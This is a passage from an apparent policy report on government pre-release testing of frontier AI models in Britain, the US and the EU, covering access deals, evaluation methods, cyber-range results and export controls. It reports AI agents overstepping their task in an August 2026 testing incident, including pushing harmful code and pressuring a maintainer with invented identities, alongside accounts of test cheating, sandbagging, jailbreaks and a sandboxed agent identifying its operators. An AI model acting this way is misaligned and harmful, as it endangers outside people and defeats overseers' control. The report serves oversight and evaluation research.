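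Some of the delay had practical causes. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had advised the taskforce a year earlier to concentrate on evaluating frontier models, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Meta's Nick Clegg objected that companies could not go through burdensome procedures in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Clegg's objection was more worrying for Britain because better engineering would not remove it.

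The first American agreements followed in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. Joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 took place within four months. Written terms seem to have helped, although the companies had also had a year to learn how to work with government testers.

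Little public information exists about Britain's access to models. In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That total includes tests done after release, so it does not show how often the 2023 promise was kept. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that, for commercial and security reasons, the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it can see, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

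The month before, Google DeepMind had gone further than testing by signing a research agreement with the institute. The agreement covers shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, and joint work on topics such as how to monitor a model's reasoning and how AI affects people's emotional wellbeing. The agreement is useful because these studies take much longer than the few weeks before a launch. But a research partnership is not a commitment to hand over every new model by a certain date.

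### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as the American centre was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that the centre had also recently renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. The five developers did not include Meta, which also builds large models.

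Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The companies also had reasons to sign. Government experts know things about weapons and enemy hackers that no company can lawfully find out, and their tests cost the developer little. RUSI adds that companies may find it easier to sell to the American government if it regards them as trusted partners. The British government can offer the expertise too, but it has much less to spend.

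Reuters found that details of the May agreements had later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website (Rozen, Acharya and Shakil).

### What an agreement has to settle

A government negotiating its own agreement should get at least these points in writing.

- Timing: how many days before launch the testers get the model, which version they get, and whether they get it again after a late change. If a study takes three weeks and the company allows one, the results will arrive after the launch.
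- Confidentiality: which officials may know that the model exists and how it performs. Staff who buy AI for the government should probably not be among them. Some secrecy is necessary, but a government that keeps even the list of models secret, as Britain does, leaves outsiders unable to check whether companies are keeping their word.
- Security: where the model runs and who can copy it. Testers can usually work through a connection to the company's own servers, so they never hold the model's parameters. Tests that use secret information are harder, because officials cannot type it into a company's computer.
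- Publication: what the testers may publish, and when. A company can reasonably ask to remove trade secrets, or to delay the details of a weakness until it has fixed it. If it can also veto the conclusions, readers have little reason to trust the reports that do appear.
- Findings: who learns the results, how soon the company must respond, and whether testers can warn other agencies or allies. In the American agreements, the companies make any improvements voluntarily.

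The agreements should also cover what happens if another government objects. Britain found out in September 2026 how much that matters.

### The hold on British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) explains that the model had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners, which did not include the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release, although American testers had received the model. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the American government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible.

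The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Officials were more worried in private. Kelly describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported a fear that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

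This at first looked like one company's decision, because in the same week the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model, which OpenAI itself rated as having a "critical" level of cyber ability. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

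A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The second was that "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason is serious. If a model can find unknown holes in government software, the people who fix them should see it early, and every extra tester could leak it. But British officials run much of the same software and also need time to fix it. The risk of a leak from the institute also has to be weighed against the risk of theft from the companies themselves, which keeping a model from an ally's testers does little to reduce. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian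 in October that the companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

The claim of a settled policy is harder to accept, because the institute had tested Astra in early September. That fits such a policy only if American officials had already finished with the model.

Anthropic had a recent reason to go along with the White House, so by September a request may have been enough without an order. In June the commerce secretary had ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from two new models, and it had shut the models down for all customers to be sure of complying. RUSI concluded at the time that a government can also order what companies offer voluntarily.

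On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Anthropic's launch as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. British testers could use the public versions of these models from launch day, but they had no time to warn the companies before release and could not test the models without their safeguards. They could not test Mythos 5.1 at all because it was not on public sale.

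Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Otherwise, the government argued its case in private. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request after lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer American line on international safety work. The next day Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), the minister credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology bosses together.

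Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least the model's launch, 40 days before The Telegraph's story, and it is unclear when the White House first made its request.

Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but did not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

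He was right to be careful. The companies had been cooperating for two years when a third party stopped them, without passing a law or even issuing a formal order. Before September, the usual worry about voluntary testing was that a company might lose interest. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States to share access to models did not prevent the stoppage. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies.

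Britain could reduce the damage from another hold without building its own frontier models. Ministers could ask Washington to limit how long an American review can delay the British one, perhaps to two weeks. They could also offer to test models alongside American officials, as the two institutes did in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the British institute rely less on privileged access and put more effort into research. That would make the institute more resilient, but the research would not show ministers what an unreleased model can do.

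### Demanding access by law

The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The office can demand access through the company's API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

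Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. It is not publicly clear whether the AI Office has formally used either power in its first four months. Requests for information can stay confidential, so the lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that the powers have not been used.

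Even when the AI Office uses these powers, they may not provide what a pre-release tester wants. The Act mostly concerns models that companies place on the European market, and the office has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates one. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company. This procedure is sensible for investigating a suspected breach, but it is unlikely to get testers a model with its safeguards removed ten days before launch.

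Supporters of compulsion argue that a legal duty would provide certainty, because it would apply to all developers, whether or not they like working with testers, and would survive a change of chief executive. Testers would also have less reason to please a company in order to get its next model. RUSI sees a further advantage in the European approach, because the powers are set out in a published law. The June 2026 American order on pre-release review, by contrast, relies on a classified threshold that outsiders cannot examine.

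In a House of Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She added that even Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, was calling for mandatory vetting. A law that only made xAI submit its models might have let officials see the problem sooner, but they would have needed another power to stop it.

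The usual objection to compelling companies to give access is that they will then do only the minimum. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. What an engineer tells a regulator might become evidence against the company. The most valuable help, such as staff explaining informally which safeguard they trust least, is also harder to require by law than the supply of a model.

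This is a good argument against relying on compulsion alone, but a weaker one against using it at all, because voluntary access can also be minimal, as the institute found in early 2024. Companies that prefer to avoid regulation also have an interest in making it sound unproductive.

Staffing enforcement is a harder problem. A regulator has to know that a new model is coming, check that the version it receives is the one the company will sell, and argue with well-paid lawyers about what counts as adequate access. The technical work requires the same scarce experts as testing.

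A smaller country also has less leverage. A British law would have force mainly because companies want to sell in Britain, and some have already delayed AI products in the much larger European market while they studied its rules. In September 2026, a British legal duty would have conflicted with an American request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and might have given them a respectable reason to refuse the White House. It would have been useless against a formal export order like the one in June, since an American company would almost certainly obey its own government first.

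A narrow duty looks better for Britain than either the present arrangement or a copy of the EU's powers. Parliament could require developers to notify the institute before launching a frontier model in Britain, and to provide both the release version and one without safeguards for a fixed number of days. A separate regulator could deal with companies that refused, so that the testers would not have to police the people they work with. Deeper cooperation could stay voluntary. Ministers have not committed to anything like this. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a month before the White House's request, Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation.

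## Testing models and keeping the tests safe

Most of the work in a government evaluation has to happen before the model arrives. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute spent four days testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release. The simulated company network for the test had taken five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

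### One evaluation, step by step

Testers first choose a specific threat, such as a model breaking into a company's network without human help, because they cannot test whether a model is "dangerous" in general. They also choose which models to test. In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models of the time. That focus suits a small team looking for new dangers, although the models it skips may have far more users.

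Then they write the tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes several kinds. Sets of questions and short hacking puzzles take the least effort to run, because a computer can mark them. In longer tasks, the model writes something like a laboratory protocol. In the most realistic ones, an AI agent has to find its own way to a target in a cyber range, a simulated computer network.

The institute keeps its best tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training and criminals cannot use the tasks as a guide. Its biology and chemistry tests each contain more than 280 unpublished questions.

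A model's score means little without a human baseline. People with PhDs or similar experience got 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones, so a model that scored 50% in biology would be well ahead of them. For hacking puzzles, the baseline is often an estimate of how long an expert would need. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a puzzle that might take a human expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. Such estimates cost much less than paying experts to sit the test, but they are less reliable. NIST has pointed out that many evaluations lack any relevant baseline.

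Next the testers give the model, usually a version without safeguards, the tools an attacker would have. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to those tools and returns the results. A poor scaffold can make a good model look weak. On a public set of programming problems in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% over the best models with only basic software.

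The institute built its own software for this stage, Inspect, and released it for free in April 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: the tasks, the method the model uses to attempt them, and the rule for scoring the results. Testers can change one part without changing the others, for example by giving the same tasks to a new model. The institute later added dozens of ready-made evaluations and a toolkit for running agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

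Scoring is easy when the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, because a program can check the answer. An expert or a second model has to mark open-ended answers. A model can mark thousands of answers quickly, but testers have to compare a sample of its marks with human marks before they trust it.

Testers also have to check for cheating. An agent may find the answer online, trick the marking program, or reach the target through a hole the testers left by mistake. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can catch cheating by reading the transcripts, which record what each agent did, and the institute has published software that picks out the passages a person should check. Some models can also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute found in 2025 that models could sometimes do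 this when told to, and it has compared ten methods of detecting it.

The results then go to the developer's engineers and to ministers. The engineers need the transcripts and the exact test conditions to reproduce and fix failures. Ministers need to know what the model can do that earlier ones could not, who could use it to do harm, and how sure the testers are.

### Measuring uplift

A model can answer expert questions correctly and still be of little use to an amateur, who may not know what to ask or may be clumsy in a laboratory. Researchers measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do, using the design of a drug trial. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare how many in each group succeed.

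Suppose 14 of 40 novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and 8 of 40 complete it without. The success rates are 35% and 20%, so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 4 to plus 34 points, so the trial would be consistent with either a large effect or none.

The result also depends on what the second group is allowed to use. If its volunteers have a search engine rather than only a textbook, they will do better, and the model will seem to add less. Comparison with people who have no AI is becoming unrealistic now that anyone can download a capable model. A government deciding how worried to be about a new model mostly needs to know what it adds to the models already available.

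Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and found methodological problems from design to interpretation. The solutions they collected include standard task libraries and test software with numbered versions, which would let a later team repeat a study under the same conditions.

Official guidance is only now being drafted. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the CAISSI draft to public comment on 24 November. Agreement on the comparison group would be especially useful, because without it two governments could report different uplift from the same model.

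Even with good guidance, an uplift study will rarely fit into the few days before a launch. Researchers have to recruit volunteers, give them time to work, and replace any dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. It is more practical to run uplift studies on models that are already available, then use quick automated tests to check whether a new model is clearly more capable than those.

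### How many attempts are enough

In spring 2026 the institute tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version had managed three. These results do not by themselves show that the new version was twice as good.

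Ten attempts with each version of a model are too few to show that a version that succeeds six times is better than one that succeeds three times. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 31% to 83% for the first and from about 11% to 60% for the second, so the two ranges overlap substantially. If the nine successes were assigned at random among the twenty attempts, one version or the other would get at least six of them about 37% of the time, even though neither was better.

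With a hundred attempts each, the same proportions would show a clear difference. Sixty successes give an interval of roughly 50% to 69%, and thirty give about 22% to 40%, so the two don't overlap. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes about four times as many attempts.

The table applies the same method (the Wilson interval) to the institute's published results on three ranges.

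| Cyber range | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a corporate network | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 11%–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31%–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11%–60% |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11%–60% |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74%–100% |
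| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76%–100% |

The number of attempts testers need depends on the question. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete an attack, and a minister may not need to know more than that. Testers need many more attempts to measure how often it succeeds, whether a new version is better, or whether a safeguard has made a difference. On the hardest puzzles in the April test, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%. Without an error bar, that 2.8-point gap is little evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

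The intervals also assume that each attempt is independent and that the testers count every attempt. Leaving out runs that did not finish, as in the GPT-6 Astra figure, can inflate a model's result if the model is more likely to get stuck when it is losing.

Extra attempts are cheap for an institute with £66 million a year. A hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000 in model use, based on the typical cost of a successful run. Finding people to read a hundred long transcripts is harder than paying for the runs. The institute has released a tool called optstop that saves effort by continuing to test where the result is still uncertain and stopping where it is already precise.

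### Giving the model enough time

Testers normally limit how much computing an agent may use in each attempt, because an agent that is getting nowhere could otherwise run for days. The limit can also stop an agent that would have succeeded. In a 2026 study, the AI Security Institute found that raising these limits let agents solve harder tasks. Its earlier work with Irregular, a security company, also found that testers need generous limits to see what recent models can do.

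Zero Energy shows how large the effect could be. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. If the institute had stopped every run at $168, it would have missed about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes and at least half of GPT-6 Astra's. With a $40 limit, it would probably have recorded no successes and might have told ministers that neither model could do it.

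The right spending limit depends on the attacker the government has in mind. A bored teenager might spend $50, a criminal gang many thousands, and a hostile state as much as it needs to. It makes sense to report the success rate at several levels of spending, since a single figure rests on an unstated assumption about who is attacking. Even then, the results are lower bounds, because an attacker with a better scaffold or more patience may get further than the testers did. The institute's trends report acknowledged that its tests may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

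### What the tests have found

The trends report of December 2025 was the institute's first public summary of two years of testing, and covered more than 30 systems. Newer models have overtaken its figures, but they show how quickly things were already moving:

- In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of cyber tasks at apprentice level. By late 2025 the figure was about 50%, and one model had completed tasks that usually need over ten years' experience.
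- Models almost never managed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more in late 2023. By mid-2025 they did so over 40% of the time.
- The best models beat the experts' score on open-ended science questions by up to 60%. In biology, where the experts got 38%, that means about 61% of the marks.
- Success in tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.
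- Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of request. The institute still found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested.

In that report, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the institute had measured a doubling every few months, and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

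In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, but that network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately left a way in. The institute then worked with SpecterOps, a security firm, to build Zero Energy, a network that followed many standard defensive practices and had no deliberate way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

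GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected this range to hold for a lot longer.

This is strong evidence that the models can break into a reasonably well-defended network without help. It is weaker evidence of what members of the public can do with them, because the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards. The institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results cannot show whether OpenAI is ahead of its rivals.

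Once a model solves a range every time, that range is of little use for measuring the next model's ability. The institute can still compare speed and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 60% less time and money than its predecessor. But the institute will soon need a harder range, and the last one took five months to build. Testing bodies will probably spend a larger share of their budgets on building tests and a smaller share on running them.

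Models that anyone can download raise a different problem because they cannot be recalled, whatever testers find. According to NIST, CAISI and then CAISSI assessed a series of Chinese models in 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in July's joint assessment with Britain, but that is little comfort. The British institute found that summer that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber skills. If that gap holds, downloadable models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between about March and June 2027, and their users could remove any safeguards. The gap may well change, but the estimate gives hospitals, banks and power companies a rough deadline to prepare. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

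### The August 2026 incident

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that its testing had caused a security incident, in which agents meant to attack a simulated network acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond their task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

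In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, included such behaviour. That rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that public versions have. It also could not be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. One agent's bad behaviour could therefore spread to other runs, which is a problem for both the statistics and security.

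Several of the causes were the institute's own decisions. It had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in its cyber ranges, where agents were attempting the most aggressive tasks. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain what happened.

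The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and the institute did not notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The institute then stopped all the runs within an hour.

Earlier signs had suggested that sandboxes were less secure than they seemed. In April the institute had put an agent in a sandbox on its research platform to see what it could learn. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of its research. In early July the institute's engineers had used frontier models to search the same platform for security mistakes. The institute was clearly thinking about the risk, but it did not revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as the models improved.

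The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and, with help from the NCSC, changed how it runs them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most work around 1 October. It had made three changes:

- Internet access is tighter, and staff now have to justify granting it.
- Monitoring follows a test while it is running, so that it can flag or block an action that goes beyond the task.
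- Designers assume that an agent may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could reach, and check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

Confining an agent more tightly may make it look weaker than it is, since real attackers can use the whole internet. This drawback seems tolerable so far. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks after it made the changes, and still found more cyber ability than it had seen before.

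The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA drew similar lessons that month in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for anyone training or evaluating highly capable agents. The agencies advise testers to assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes, to use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible, and to limit communication between agents. The last two measures would have made it harder for the British agents to reuse each other's accounts. They also recommend drills, a way for affected outsiders to report problems, and notifying the government after an incident.

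Notifying the government is a useful check on a company, but it does little when the tester is itself part of the government. A less open body than the British institute could have kept quiet. To its credit, the institute published its findings, contacted those affected, and said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

A testing body is therefore itself a source of risk. It gives hostile tasks to the most capable models with their safeguards removed, which hardly any ordinary user can do. The danger also grows as the models improve, even if the tests stay the same. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time in simulations where it could do no harm. A government setting up a taskforce should pay for live monitoring before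 its first dangerous test, give someone outside the evaluation team the power to stop a test, and decide in advance who will investigate if something goes wrong.

### What these tests leave out

Tests for dangerous abilities measure the best a model can do, while most users depend on it rarely going wrong. Testers should be alarmed if a model breaks into a network in one attempt out of ten. But a housing office whose model gets nine letters out of ten right would still have to check every letter. Even with a model that was right 99% of the time, a department that wrote 10,000 letters a month would send out 100 with mistakes, and the Zero Energy results would not help it predict which ones.

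Automated tests are also poorly suited to some of the work offices do. In draft guidance summarised by ExecutiveGov, NIST advised that they work best on structured, stable tasks with answers that a program can verify. They work less well when quality is a matter of judgement, when conditions keep changing, or when a person works alongside the model. For example, a tired or rushed caseworker may accept a wrong summary they would have caught in a test.

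Bias is missing because neither the list of tasks that NIST publishes for CAISI nor the narrower British remit of 2025 makes it a focus of testing.

Some failures are specific to one workplace. A model may misread a hospital's local abbreviations, use the old version of a benefits rule that changed last month, or lose the second page of every scanned form. Staff who will use the model can find these faults by trying it on their own documents, but a national institute cannot practically test for them all.

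## Turning test results into decisions about release

In Britain, only the developer can stop the launch of a model that the AI Security Institute finds alarming. In the United States, a government letter in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. Most government responses to test results fall between these two cases.

### What a finding can lead to

| Consequence | Who decides | What a developer can do if it disagrees |
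|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer | Ignore it |
| Public report | The testing body, within its agreement with the developer | Ask for cuts or a delay, or publish a reply |
| Technical standard | A standards body, usually with industry members | Argue during the drafting, or decline to adopt it |
| Negotiated limit on who gets the model | Formally the developer, at the government's request | Refuse, and risk something stricter |
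| Legal ban | A minister or agency with powers under a statute | Apply for a licence, appeal or sue, as far as the law allows |

Private advice is probably the most useful of these in most cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. A developer usually wants to fix a weakness that attackers could exploit, and can often do so quickly. Advice is much weaker when the remedy is to postpone a launch while a rival prepares its own. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action if the company and the public testers disagree about safety.

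A standard affects every developer, including those whose models nobody has tested. It is not binding at first, but over a period of years a hospital can write it into a contract, an insurer can ask about it, and a court may come to treat it as what a careful company would have done.

### The British approach: advice that may become a standard

In September 2026 Andy Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute followed on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which set out the practices it thought developers most urgently needed. The institute argued that models had improved faster than several of the methods for managing their risks, and that some risks now arise earlier, while a company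 is still developing a model.

A company's own staff may use a powerful model for weeks before its public release. If an agent breaks out of a test environment during those weeks, a government that controls only the release will act too late.

The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", and that the practices could later inform formal technical standards. This approach suits a body that relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. It also fits the work of the international network of institutes, which finished its first guidance on evaluation practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its weakness is that the developers who most need a practice can decline to adopt it.

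On 6 December, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. This argument is stronger against a testing duty that would delay every launch than against a reserve power to stop one. A company is unlikely to give up the British market over a power that ministers might use once in a decade, although it might if it expected them to use it unpredictably.

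### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The American order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that in April 2026 the company offered it only to selected partners. The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives attending, but cancelled at the last minute after some of them objected. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days of early government access. The version President Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

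In the order, the White House gave agencies until 1 August to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark would be a secret set of tests of cyber ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

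The agencies have unequal roles:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the benchmark and the framework together.
- The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Department of War.
- The White House chief of staff, the science adviser and NIST advise on the design.

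The order does not mention CAISSI, which was still called CAISI in June. Nor does it include NIST, the centre's parent, among those the NSA director consults about a particular model, so the centre has no guaranteed part in the main decision. It may still have some influence through the TRAINS Taskforce, to which the NSA belongs. CSIS worried that the chief of staff's role put politics ahead of expertise, but the order leaves the designation itself to the NSA.

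The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer could finish its review on time and still be months from a public launch.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists other weaknesses. Developers can decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find a serious risk. The order also provided no new money. If federal systems hold sensitive details of many companies' models, they become a more attractive target for hackers.

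### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Anthropic received the order to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and took both models offline.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details. It said officials had described to it only one narrow jailbreak, or way round the safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. By Anthropic's account, the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable that opened up the full cyber abilities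 of the more advanced model.

The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders have little information with which to assess it. CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* gives Anthropic some support. It found that the private-sector reports behind the decision described abilities that older, open-source and Chinese models already had.

Anthropic had voluntarily let the US government and the British institute attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. So a developer could cooperate with two governments' testers and still lose its product afterwards over a flaw that other companies had reported.

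The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used this power to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Applying it to every foreigner, including those living in America, was unprecedented.

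A company in Anthropic's position has few ways to challenge an export decision. It can apply for a licence or appeal within the department. But the Act exempts these decisions from the law that businesses ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, which leaves mainly constitutional arguments. Those take far longer to resolve than a company can keep its product off the market.

Anthropic negotiated instead. In late June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days.

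In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. These commitments arose from a dispute over one jailbreak. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed, according to the broadcaster DW.

Anthropic wrote that government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

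### The staged release of GPT-5.6

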